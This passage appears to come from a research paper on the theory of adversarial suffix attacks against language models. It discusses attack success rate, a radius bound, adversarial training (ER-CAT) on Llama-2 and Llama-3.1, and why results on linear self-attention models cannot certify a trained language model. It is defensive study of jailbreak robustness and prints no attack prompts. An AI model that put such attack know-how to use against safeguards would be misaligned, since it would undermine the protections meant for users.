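It can also predict a trend that researchers would otherwise have no reason to look for. The result on suffix length led to a useful experiment, even though the data do not single out the square root. The radius bound's prediction would be just as easy to test by training the same language model at several values of ε, with all other settings fixed, and measuring both ASR and usefulness. If ASR fell only where the model also stopped answering ordinary questions, the mechanism in the regression model would be the right one, but if usefulness held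 steady, the fall in ASR would need a different explanation.

A theorem can also suggest a method, which may work even if the theorem's explanation is wrong. Given the Llama-2 results, a developer could reasonably try ER-CAT, but would have to test it on each new model because the theory did not predict the poor result on Llama-3.1.

None of these theorems can certify a trained language model. A certificate requires an inequality that holds for that model's own parameters, and no result connects the risk of a linear self-attention model to the risk of a language model. Even a closer match between the two models would not be enough, because the theorems bound an average over random regression tasks, not the loss on a particular prompt.
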